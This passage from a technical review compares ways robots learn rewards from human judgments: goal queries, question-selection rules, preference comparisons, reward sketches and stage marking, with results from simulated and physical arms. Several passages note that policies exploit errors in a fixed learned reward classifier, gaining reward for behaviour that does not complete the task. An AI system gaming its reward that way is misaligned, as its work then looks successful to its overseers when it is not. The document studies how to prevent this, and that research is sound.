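where $H$ is the entropy. Four classifiers that all return 0.5 have a disagreement of 0. If two return 0.05 and two return 0.95, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement is 0.49. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses this kind of rule to sort words, and gives the example of a neutral word such as "table". Asking whether it is positive or negative is a poor question, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the people who answer.

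For a robot, disagreement could also reveal false positives. Separately trained networks may well disagree about an arm position that was not in their training data. If they all make the same mistake, however, the robot would not ask about that position under this rule, though it would under RAQ. Li and colleagues also use a classifier's uncertainty in MURAL, but only to guide exploration, without asking anyone.

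### The closest test of the rule

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) combines questions about the highest predicted reward with three other kinds. Its program learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses the model to make up rollouts, and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Every round contains four rollouts: one on which four classifiers disagree most, one with the highest predicted reward, one with the lowest, and one as different as possible from everything labelled so far.

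In one test, a point had to travel across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The first high-reward questions were about a corner beyond the goal, because the reward model wrongly predicted even higher reward further in the same direction. The answer "neutral" corrected this error before the policy could exploit it. Later, the high-reward questions were concentrated inside the goal, where the model's predictions were already correct, while the disagreement questions were concentrated at the edges of the goal and the trap and refined the model's estimate of their shapes.

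Reddy and colleagues then left out one type of question at a time. In the navigation task, performance dropped only when they left out the disagreement questions. In a car-racing game played from images, leaving out the low-reward questions hurt performance most, because without them the car rarely produced examples of driving off the road.

These results seem to be only limited evidence against RAQ's rule. The navigation test measured how well the reward model classified points from all over the square, but Singh and colleagues say a robot's classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. The racing test did measure the car's performance. In both tests, however, removing one type of question left three others that could make up for it, and no version used high-reward questions alone. Also, a program answered the questions in place of a user.

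### Questions that separate good policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, also hold that a reward needs to be accurate only where it affects the policy. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes make sense in the time it has. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

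To find such questions, the program draws several reward functions that fit the answers so far and trains a policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks whatever would reduce that uncertainty most. In two simulated tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of its movements. The table shows how far the learned policy fell short of one trained on the true reward, after 20 questions:

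| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the candidate policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Learn most about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Improve most on the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |

Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the reward worked no better than asking at random, which supports the case against uncertainty sampling. The new rule had a less consistent advantage on standard movement tasks with neural networks, and did worse than random questions on a few of them. It also needed about 40 hours of computing for the swimming task, compared with two or three for the other rules. Lindner and colleagues assume that practice takes little time or effort, which isn't true of a physical arm.

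### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Uncertainty remains the usual basis for choosing questions. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the learner finishes an episode and then asks for feedback on the state-action pairs it is least certain about. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which fruit a harvesting robot can reach, and compares four rules for choosing which images to label. Starting from ten labelled examples, two rules reached up to 94 percent accuracy and the others 91 to 93 percent. Differences this small may be chance, because three of the four rules rely on the classifier's probabilities, and for a yes-or-no question all three should pick the image with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. The study measures the classifier's accuracy but does not train a policy that could exploit its mistakes.

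*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from preference comparisons, found only a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs of clips instead of random ones. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more. A goal query covers a single image, so this finding may not transfer, but it may mean that asking about a short video would help more than choosing the image more carefully.

Other recent work looks for gaps in what the person has already taught. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies aspects of a task that the demonstrations left unclear, describes them to the person in words and asks for new demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about such aspects through preference comparisons. *CRED* (2026) also designs new environments for its comparisons, since the current scene may not allow an informative question. In the book task, a question about a gap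 might be whether the right slot also counts, which is the question RAQ tends to miss.

None of these studies compares its rule with RAQ's on a robot's success classifier. Outside robotics, *ADVISE* (2023) uses both the highest-score rule and uncertainty sampling to screen research papers. The reason for asking about the highest scores is different there, because a person has to check every relevant paper anyway. For robots, the only direct comparison seems to be the one Singh and colleagues mention without figures.

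## How well have goal queries worked on real robots?

Singh and colleagues tested their methods in simulation, where they could repeat every training run, and then on a physical robot arm. VICE-RAQ, which combines questions to a person with automatic negative examples, did best or tied for best on every task. The size of its lead is less certain than the published success rates make it appear.

### Five methods in simulation

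The simulated arm had two tasks besides pushing the mug, also with only 48-by-48-pixel images as input. One was to pull a cabinet door open by 45 degrees with a hook on its hand. The door started closed in half of the attempts and up to 15 degrees open in the rest. The other was to pick up a tennis ball from a patch of table 10 centimetres square and hold it within 3 centimetres of a point 20 centimetres above the table.

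Each task came with 10 success images. The methods that use queries made one every 25,000 steps for the mug, every 10,000 for the door and every 1,000 for the ball. Singh and colleagues trained each method five times per task, with different random starting values. They also included a sparse reward computed from the true positions.

| Method | Mug | Door | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | All runs succeed | Nearly 100 percent success in all runs | Clearly the best |
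| VICE | All runs succeed | Some runs succeed | Slightly better than RAQ |
| RAQ | Some runs succeed | Some runs succeed | Slightly worse than VICE |
| Fixed classifier | Some runs succeed | At most one run succeeds | Most runs fail |
| True sparse reward | Some runs succeed | At most one run succeeds | Most runs fail |

RAQ's result on the mug task is unclear. The paper's text reports that it failed in some runs, but the plot's caption describes it as comparable to VICE-RAQ.

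VICE-RAQ was also more consistent. Its five runs had similar results by the end of training, while runs of RAQ and VICE varied widely. Consistency matters on a physical robot because every failed run wastes hours of practice.

For each task and method, the team first tuned how often to update the classifier and whether to use mixup. They then trained everything again from scratch for the published results, rather than reporting the luckiest runs from tuning. But someone who wants to teach a real robot one new task can't run dozens of trial trainings first.

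### Three tasks on a Sawyer arm

For the physical tests, the team used a Sawyer arm, and the policy again received only camera images, now of 84 by 84 pixels. The three tasks were the ones with the mug, the cloth and the bookshelf. A person supplied 80 success examples for each. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded in ten attempts, in percent:

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
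|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Book | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The fixed classifier never succeeded, which fits the earlier argument that policies exploit a fixed reward model. For the cloth, either questions or automatic negatives were enough on their own. Questions alone worked better than automatic negatives alone for the mug, but worse for the book. The two remedies therefore seem to correct different weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine them.

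The success rate on the mug task rose from 0 to 100 percent, which is surprising because VICE-RAQ used 25 queries, so the answers could add at most 25 success examples to the original 80. The new images came from the robot's own attempts and may have shown the arm in positions missing from the person's pictures.

VICE may also have needed more practice. It solved the simulated mug task in all five runs, but those runs were much longer. The simulated arm took 25,000 steps between one question and the next, four times the 6,200 steps in the real arm's entire training. VICE's success rate of zero on the real arm therefore doesn't show that it would have failed with longer training.

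### How much work was the labelling?

| Task | Steps | Training time | Questions | Share of steps | Average time between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 6,200 | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0.40 percent | 3.6 minutes |
| Cloth | 25,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 0.20 percent | 4.8 minutes |
| Book | 19,000 | 3 hours | 75 | 0.39 percent | 2.4 minutes |

If an answer takes five seconds, the person spends about two minutes answering questions for the mug, four for the cloth and six for the book. Labelling every step at that speed would take about 9, 35 and 26 hours respectively. A person labelled between 105 and 155 images per task, including the success examples.

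Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that, besides answering questions, the person in these experiments had to reset the scene by hand, for example by moving the mug to a new starting position so that the arm could try again. That person had to stay near the robot for the whole training run, so answering a question every few minutes added little work.

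Singh and colleagues consider about 50 questions per run a non-trivial number, and list the need for a person's labels as a limitation. They also note that their method doesn't transfer what it learns between tasks. A robot that has learned to push one mug still needs a new classifier, new success examples and new questions to push a very similar one. They suggest training a classifier on many tasks, as Xie and colleagues did.

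### How strong is the evidence?

Ten attempts are few. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ in each attempt succeeds in all ten with probability $p^{10}$. The lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 2.5 percent:

$$p^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.69$$

A policy that succeeds in all ten attempts could therefore still fail almost a third of the time in the long run. By the same method, a policy that never succeeds in ten attempts could have a true success rate as high as 31 percent, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent.

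This objection doesn't apply to the large differences in the table. Two equally good policies would almost never score 10 and 0. The difference between 10 for VICE-RAQ and 6 for RAQ on the mug task is much weaker evidence. If the two were equally good, chance would split their 16 successes in 20 total attempts at least this unevenly about 9 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that Singh and colleagues don't state how many policies they trained for each entry in the table. The ten attempts measure how well a finished policy performs, not how often training produces a good one. If they trained only one policy per entry, an unlucky run could account for a zero. Their simulations make this plausible for RAQ and VICE, which both solved the door task in some runs and failed in others.

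The same doubt applies to VICE-RAQ's perfect scores. If it had one training run per task, it succeeded in three runs out of three, which is compatible with a method that works only 29 percent of the time. The simulations are better evidence of reliability, since VICE-RAQ succeeded in all five runs on the mug task and did nearly as well on the door. Together, the results are good evidence that questions help, but they don't establish how much.

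### Training without anyone resetting the scene

A year later, Zhu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2019 experiments, tried to remove the person from the training by using VICE without questions or manual resets. Their robot was a three-fingered hand whose only sensor was a camera. It learned to turn a valve to a given angle and to slide four beads along a rod until two were at each end.

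Leaving out the resets caused a problem that a better reward would not have solved. In simulation, the hand often brought an object close to its goal during training, but the finished policy failed when the object started somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in training, since an object that reaches the goal tends to stay there and the policy gets little practice at moving it from other positions.

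To solve this, they trained a second policy that disturbs the scene. The two policies take turns for a fixed number of steps. The first learns mainly from the VICE reward, while the second is rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar images. To measure how unfamiliar an image is, they trained one network to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. Its predictions are good for images it has trained on often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image.

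For the reward, the person supplied only 200 success images per task, which took less than an hour to collect. The robot then trained unattended, taking about 5 hours to learn one task and about 17 to learn the other, although the paper gives conflicting information about which was which. The policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while policies trained with VICE alone failed from most. In a later test with the beads, after about 20 hours of training, the policy succeeded in more than 80 percent of ten attempts, compared with 10 percent for random movements.

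Two hundred images are not many more than the 105 to 155 that people labelled in the 2019 experiments. This suggests that extra pictures at the start can replace questions, at least for some tasks. However, the robot practised for longer, and the tasks suited unattended training because beads can't come off their rod and a valve stays in place. A mug that falls off the table would stop the training until somebody picked it up.

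### Why did a fixed classifier work in 2024?

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) went back to a classifier that stays fixed during training. With HIL-SERL, a successor to the SERL software package, they taught one or two robot arms to insert a memory card into a computer, assemble a shelf, fit a car dashboard and flip an object in a pan, among other tasks.

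To train the classifier, a person steers the robot through the task with a 3D mouse and presses a button when the task is complete. About ten short recordings provide around 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, and the procedure takes about five minutes. Many of these images are neighbouring frames of the same recording, so they contain far less information than 1,200 separate photographs would. The classifier gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

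The person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations before training. While the robot practises, the person can take over when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. These corrections are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves.

The results were far better than in 2019. The trained policies succeeded in all 100 evaluation attempts on each task, which puts the lower end of the 95 percent interval for each success rate at 96 percent. They also succeeded in all ten attempts at assembling the complete shelf. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Policies trained by imitation succeeded only about half the time on average, even though for most tasks they had learned from a comparable number of demonstrations and corrections.

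In Singh and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the fixed classifier failed on every real task. Several differences between the studies could explain this, but nobody has tested them separately. Luo and colleagues collected 1,000 failure images by steering the robot through the task, so the classifier trained on situations the robot was likely to meet. Demonstrations and corrections probably kept the policy near those situations, where the classifier was reliable. Luo and colleagues also processed the images with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs.

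Another difference is that people sometimes corrected the classifier before the robot began training. If it accepted failures or rejected successes, they recorded more images of those cases and added them to the classifier's training data. This resembles a goal query, except that a person, rather than a selection rule, identifies the errors.

The classifiers were between 95 and 99 percent accurate on test images, but even this accuracy can allow frequent false rewards. If a classifier accepted 3 percent of failure images, with errors occurring at random, it would give at least one false reward in about 95 percent of failed attempts lasting 100 steps. The policies' success rates suggest that the real errors were much less harmful. They may have been concentrated on images where the task was almost complete, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure where errors occur.

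Luo and colleagues also tested the system on three tasks without demonstrations or corrections, and it failed completely on all of them despite having a good classifier. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card in 48 percent of attempts and never completed the dashboard task. Much of the help people gave therefore concerned how to do the task, which Singh and colleagues had wanted to leave to the robot.

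In one task, the arm had to use a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower without toppling the tower. People labelled every attempt themselves. Training took 10,000 steps, with 20 per attempt, so a person gave about 500 labels in an hour and a quarter, or one every nine seconds. Corrections would have been impractical with a fast-moving whip, so the robot started from 30 demonstrations instead. After training, it succeeded in all 100 evaluation attempts.

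### One label for a whole attempt

Labelling every attempt has since become practical for much longer tasks. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In November 2025 the company described how such a model can improve through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task many times, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. Their verdict determines the reward:

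$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. In a successful attempt, the total reward from any moment onwards is minus the number of steps left. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. It can then score individual movements, even though people labelled only whole attempts.

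Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 100 steps. Ten steps later, it predicts 80. The robot used 10 steps and got 20 closer to the end, so those movements were 10 steps better than expected. If the shirt had slipped and the new prediction were 130, the movements would have been 40 steps worse than expected. The difference from what was expected is called the advantage.

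The policy then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad. Each training example includes a short text indicating whether the advantage was above a threshold for the task. Movements a person made to correct the robot always count as good. When the robot is working, it always receives the text for a good advantage, so it produces the kind of movement that went well in training.

The number of labels depended on the task:

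| Task | Attempts per round | Rounds | Labels in total | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 | 2 | 600 | Over 90 percent |
| Assemble cardboard boxes | 960, of which 360 with corrections | 2 | 1,920 | About 90 percent for folding and for labelling the box |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 | 2 | 1,200 | 97 percent |

These are many more answers than the 25 to 75 used in 2019, but each covers far more behaviour. The arms receive 50 commands per second and folding may take up to 200 seconds, so one label can cover 10,000 commands. Robot time has also grown. If every attempt at the box used its full ten minutes, the 1,920 attempts would take 320 hours. A company can divide that time among several robots, but a single household could not.

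The collar test is the clearest example of human judgments changing a robot's behaviour. The model could already fold shirts, but from the chosen starting position it often left the collar facing down. People applied a stricter definition of success, and the robot changed its behaviour after two rounds of practice. This took no new demonstrations or corrections, and nobody had to write a formula for where the collar should be.

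Practice also more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the harder tasks of folding varied laundry and making espresso, and cut the failure rate by about half. People's ratings supplied both the training labels and the final success rates, so any systematic mistake in the ratings would affect both. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system still relies on people to label attempts, make corrections and reset the scene.

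In March 2026 Physical Intelligence turned to short steps that require great precision, such as quickly aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw (*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*). A small network learns these steps by trial and error on top of the large model, with a few hours or even minutes of practice.

### What remains of the 2019 recipe?

| Part of the recipe | Hand without resets, 2020 | HIL-SERL, 2024 | Laundry and boxes, 2025 |
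|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels instead of a formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reuse of old attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A classifier that judges single images | Yes | Yes, except for Jenga | No |
| Automatic negative examples | Yes | No | No |
| No demonstrations | Yes | No | No |
| Questions about images the program selects | No | No | No |

Researchers still use the idea that people can define a task by judging results. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey, cites HIL-SERL as an example of combining demonstrations, a success classifier and human corrections, and describes the human help as progressively reduced. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey from the same month, lists three options for judging a real robot's attempts: a person, a hand-written check or a learned reward model.

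Researchers went back to using demonstrations because success labels are useful only after the robot has done something worth labelling, and a robot rarely slides a memory card into its slot by chance. Demonstrations have also become easier to record. With a 3D mouse, each takes about ten seconds, and 20 to 30 take only a few minutes, so the objection that they require too much work is weaker than it was in 2019.

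The practice of asking a person about only selected attempts disappeared for a related reason. Singh and colleagues used it because learning took too many attempts for a person to judge them all. A policy that starts from demonstrations needs far fewer, and somebody is often present to reset the scene anyway. If that person judges every attempt, the program doesn't have to choose which ones to ask about. The final judgment also no longer depends on a classifier that the policy could exploit, although the value function that spreads this judgment over the individual steps can still make mistakes.

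However, labelling 1,920 attempts for a single task is again a lot of work. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling with a vision-language model trained to judge progress and completion. A rule like RAQ's could also select the attempts most worth labelling by hand, but none of these later systems tried one.

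## What else can people be asked?

A goal query shows a person one image and asks whether the task is complete. The answer covers a single state and leaves out how the robot got there. Researchers have tried other kinds of question, which cover more of the robot's behaviour but usually take more of the person's time:

| Question | What the person sees | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Goal query | One image | Whether this state counts as success |
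| Preference comparison | Two clips | Which one is better |
| Reward sketch | A video of one rollout | A progress value for every frame |
| Stage boundaries | A video of one demonstration | The frames where each stage starts and ends |
| Preferences on named qualities | Two whole rollouts | Which one is better in each respect, such as speed or care |

Numerical scores, which Daniel and colleagues collected for a few grasps, are another option, but people find it hard to keep them consistent.

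### Turning choices into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and asked them to choose the clip "in which better things happen". People could also call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the program discarded any pair that got a "can't tell".

A neural network then learns a reward function that would explain the choices. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of its predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores, gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

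$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is $7.39/(7.39+2.72) = 0.73$. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption about demonstrations.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the answer:

$$L = -\left[\,\mu \log P + (1-\mu)\log(1-P)\,\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. With $P = 0.73$, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. When the person chooses B, training raises the predicted rewards in clip B and lowers those in clip A. The answer doesn't indicate which moment made the difference, so the network has to infer that from many comparisons.

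People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is clearly better. If the clips' total predicted rewards differ by 10, a single wrong answer produces a loss of 10 and could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. This changes the predicted probability to $0.9P + 0.05$ and limits the loss from a mistake to about 3.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Comparisons can rank behaviours without showing whether any is good enough. If both clips show failures, the better one still gets the higher reward. This helps a robot that has never succeeded, but someone has to decide when the task counts as done.

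### What 700 comparisons achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including making a one-legged hopper and a four-legged robot move forward and making an arm reach for a point. Each task had its own reward function, but the learner never received it. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Contractors who didn't know the tasks made the comparisons for six of them, and one of the researchers made them for the other two.

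The contractors were told what counted as good behaviour. For the hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height, so someone had already put the reward into words. For the four-legged robot, they were told to give priority to standing upright, and their answers then worked better than error-free answers computed from the true reward.

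The method was more useful for behaviour that had no reward formula. In less than an hour, the researchers answered 900 questions and taught the hopper to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time.

Christiano and colleagues also tried several variations with computed answers. Comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores, even though the scores were exact. They suggest this is because rewards vary so much in size that a network has trouble predicting them. Asking all the questions at the start worked poorly, because the reward model then captured only part of the true reward.

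### The objection from 2019

Singh and colleagues consider comparisons impractical for a physical robot. They point out that the 2017 method needed about 1,000 questions and tens of millions of steps, while theirs needed at most 75 questions and tens of thousands of steps. They also argue that comparisons are hard to answer early in training, when every rollout may be equally bad. If both clips show an arm waving far from the mug, the person can only call a tie, and the reward model learns little.

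Goal queries have a similar weakness, since nearly every answer early in training is "no". Singh and colleagues' robot got through this period with the help of 80 success examples, which the 2017 method didn't have. Such examples wouldn't help with a backflip, because a hopper standing before the flip looks the same as one standing after it. Much of the difference in the number of steps also comes from the learning algorithm, since Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learning, while Singh and colleagues reused old data.

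### Exploring before the first question

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with both problems. Their robot first explores for 10,000 steps without any human answers. Its reward during this time depends on how far each state is from the states it has already visited:

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the replay buffer. The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 units away and 0 if it is 1 unit away. The robot therefore looks for unfamiliar states, so the first clips show varied behaviour for a person to compare.

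After this, the robot learns from comparisons by running soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm that Singh and colleagues also used. Whenever new answers change the reward model, the program recalculates the reward for every step in the buffer.

In most tests, a program gave the answers by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 answers on each of three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also ran the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, but it did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six simulated manipulation tasks. On a four-legged walking task, recalculating old rewards improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

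Lee and colleagues then answered questions themselves, teaching a hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, but both teams judged the result by eye and may have had different standards. The number of questions was now similar to that for goal queries, but only in simulation.

### Drawing a curve of progress

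A comparison gives one answer for two clips. In Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues' *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), people give a value for every frame instead. A person moves a cursor through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task has progressed. The curve must enter a green band at the top of the scale wherever the task is complete.

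People largely agreed on which frames of a rollout showed more progress, but not on the scale. One person might draw a grasped block at 0.4 and another at 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore don't train the reward model to reproduce the curve. They take two frames of the same rollout, $x$ and $x'$, where the curve is more than 0.2 higher at $x'$, and use the loss

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\; r(x) - r(x') + 0.1\right)$$

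The loss is zero once the predicted reward for $x'$ is at least 0.1 higher than for $x$. Suppose the person drew $x$ at 0.3 and $x'$ at 0.6, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.55. The loss is 0.05, and it would be the same if the person had drawn them at 0.4 and 0.8.

A second loss, with ten times the weight, covers success by pushing the predicted reward to at least 0.9 for frames where the sketch is above 0.85 and to at most 0.7 for frames where it is below 0.85. A sketch therefore combines a ranking, as in a preference comparison, with a judgment of success, as in a goal query.

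Cabi and colleagues stored everything their robot arm did, whatever the task. People sketched 894 rollouts for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The collection for the first two tasks contained about 38,000 rollouts, so people sketched only about 2 or 3 percent of it for each task, and the reward model scored the rest. The policies learned from these recordings without further practice. The success rates, in percent, were:

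| Task | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green object | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Stack green on red | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Each condition had only ten starting arrangements. The cloth policy succeeded in 74 percent of 50 attempts. The lifting and stacking policies almost always failed when they were trained with the same reward models but only on recordings of the task itself. So a big advantage of a learned reward is that it can make old recordings of other tasks useful.

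The first reward model was rarely good enough. Policies found behaviour that it wrongly scored highly, and people then sketched rewards for some of those rollouts to correct it. This usually took two or three rounds.

Cabi and colleagues also used sketches during live training, to teach an arm to insert a USB key into a computer. They started with 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 sketches as the arm practised. The arm's success rate, averaged over three runs, exceeded 80 percent within eight hours. The number of added sketches was similar to the 25 to 75 answers in Singh and colleagues' work, but each sketch covered up to 150 steps instead of one image.

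### Marking the stages of a task

Progress values can also come from elapsed time, without any human answers. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain why this fails for folding a T-shirt. Flattening the shirt takes much longer in some demonstrations than in others, so the same flat shirt can have a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Their remedy is to have people mark the first and last frame of each stage. The program calculates the average share of the total time that each stage takes, $\bar\alpha_k$, and fills in the values between the marks. For a frame at time $t$ in stage $k$, which runs from $s_k$ to $e_k$, the progress is

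$$y_t = \sum_{j<k}\bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

In the simpler of two marking schemes, grabbing the shirt takes 5 percent of the time, moving it to the centre 5, flattening it 25, folding it 55 and putting it away 10. A shirt that is ready to fold therefore has a value of 0.35, however long the flattening took. Halfway through folding, the value is $0.35 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.625$. Progress within a stage is still measured by elapsed time, so the value keeps rising if the person pauses.

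People marked five stages in 500 demonstrations and eight stages in 200 others. The team discarded recordings with serious mistakes, which left the reward model without examples of failure. To imitate lost progress, they added earlier frames in reverse order to the ends of training clips. This technique comes from ReWiND, a reward model whose progress labels are based on elapsed time.

SARM was tested on 36 attempts by a real robot, of which a third succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. It sorted 35 correctly, compared with 30 without the reversed frames and 27 for ReWiND. With only the 500 simply marked recordings, it sorted 32 correctly, and with only the 200 detailed ones, it sorted 20. The larger set covered more situations, which apparently mattered more than detailed marks.

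The team used the reward model to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a policy should imitate. A short stretch of movement has full weight if it raises progress by more than 0.01, no weight if progress falls, and usually something in between otherwise. The table shows successes in 12 attempts:

| Training | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything equally | 1 | 0 |
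| Imitate only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weights from ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |

The advantage over equal imitation is clear, but the difference between 8 and 3 successes for the crumpled shirt is less certain. If the two policies were equally good, their 11 successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 10 percent of the time.

Every new task needs its own list of stages and marks. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these separate lists with 21 basic actions, such as pushing and pouring, that recur in many tasks. One network recognizes the current action, and another uses that action to predict how much of the task remains. People then annotate about 100 of the first policy's attempts, and the robot practises with the reward model and no further labels. The success rate rose from 58 to 100 percent for folding shorts and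 from 50 to 90 percent for cleaning a whiteboard.

SARM2 returns to a time-based training target, the fraction of the recording that remains. A flat shirt can therefore again have different target values in a fast and a slow demonstration. Chen and colleagues found this target easier to use for attempts of varying length.

### Several answers about the same pair

Sometimes neither rollout is better overall. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting toast on a plate. In one rollout it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. If people are evenly split on which is better, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when both rollouts have the same total reward. The reward model then learns from this pair only that the two faults are equally bad.

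Torne and colleagues ask people to watch two whole rollouts side by side and say which is better on each quality separately, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. The reward model, built on a vision-language model, takes a video and the name of one quality and returns a score for that quality. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss for each quality. Because the name is ordinary text, people can use different words for the same quality, such as "fast" and "speed".

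The policy also receives the scores as text. During training, it learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, given that attempt's scores. When the robot is working, the text specifies the desired scores, such as high speed and hygiene. Amin and colleagues used a similar method to train their laundry-folding robot, but with a single label that marks movements as good or bad.

The table shows how often policies succeeded on a real arm, in percent, with 20 attempts per method:

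| Task | Pairs compared | Qualities | Separate preferences | One overall preference | Imitation plus successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 5 | 94 | 77 | 65 |
| Put toast on a plate | 295 | 5 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10 | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 3 | 81 | 19 | 29 |

When people gave only one overall preference per pair, they compared many more pairs to make up for it, including 1,492 for the toast. Matching the number of answers for the shorts would have taken too long, so the team collected fewer but still spent more time on them.

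The cube task favours the new method by design, since a policy trained on a single overall preference cannot take the choice of bowl as an input. On the other three tasks, separate preferences led to success in 73 percent of attempts on average, compared with 39 percent for one overall preference.

Separate scores also let the policy combine qualities that never occurred together in its training data. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included both fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow placements on the right peg. The policy learned to put the nut on the right peg quickly, while policies trained with the other methods did not.

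People named the qualities themselves only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. The other tasks had fixed lists, so someone had to decide in advance which qualities would matter.

### How long do answers take, and how reliable are they?

The studies used different robots and tasks, so their numbers give only a rough idea of the work involved:

| Study | Answers for one task | What one answer covers | Time |
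|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 25 to 75, plus 80 success examples | One image | Not reported |
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 | Two clips of 1.5 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds per answer |
| Cabi and colleagues | 585 to 1,201 | A rollout of up to 20 seconds | Hundreds of frames per minute |
| SARM | 700 | A whole demonstration | Not reported |
| Torne and colleagues | 239 to 325 pairs, with 3 to 10 qualities each | Two whole rollouts | Per answer, 1.85 times as fast as one overall preference |

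At 3 to 5 seconds each, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. If a person sketches 300 frames a minute, the 1,201 stacking rollouts take about 13 hours. Answering several questions about the same pair of videos saves time because the person watches them only once, but five questions still take about 2.7 times as long as one.

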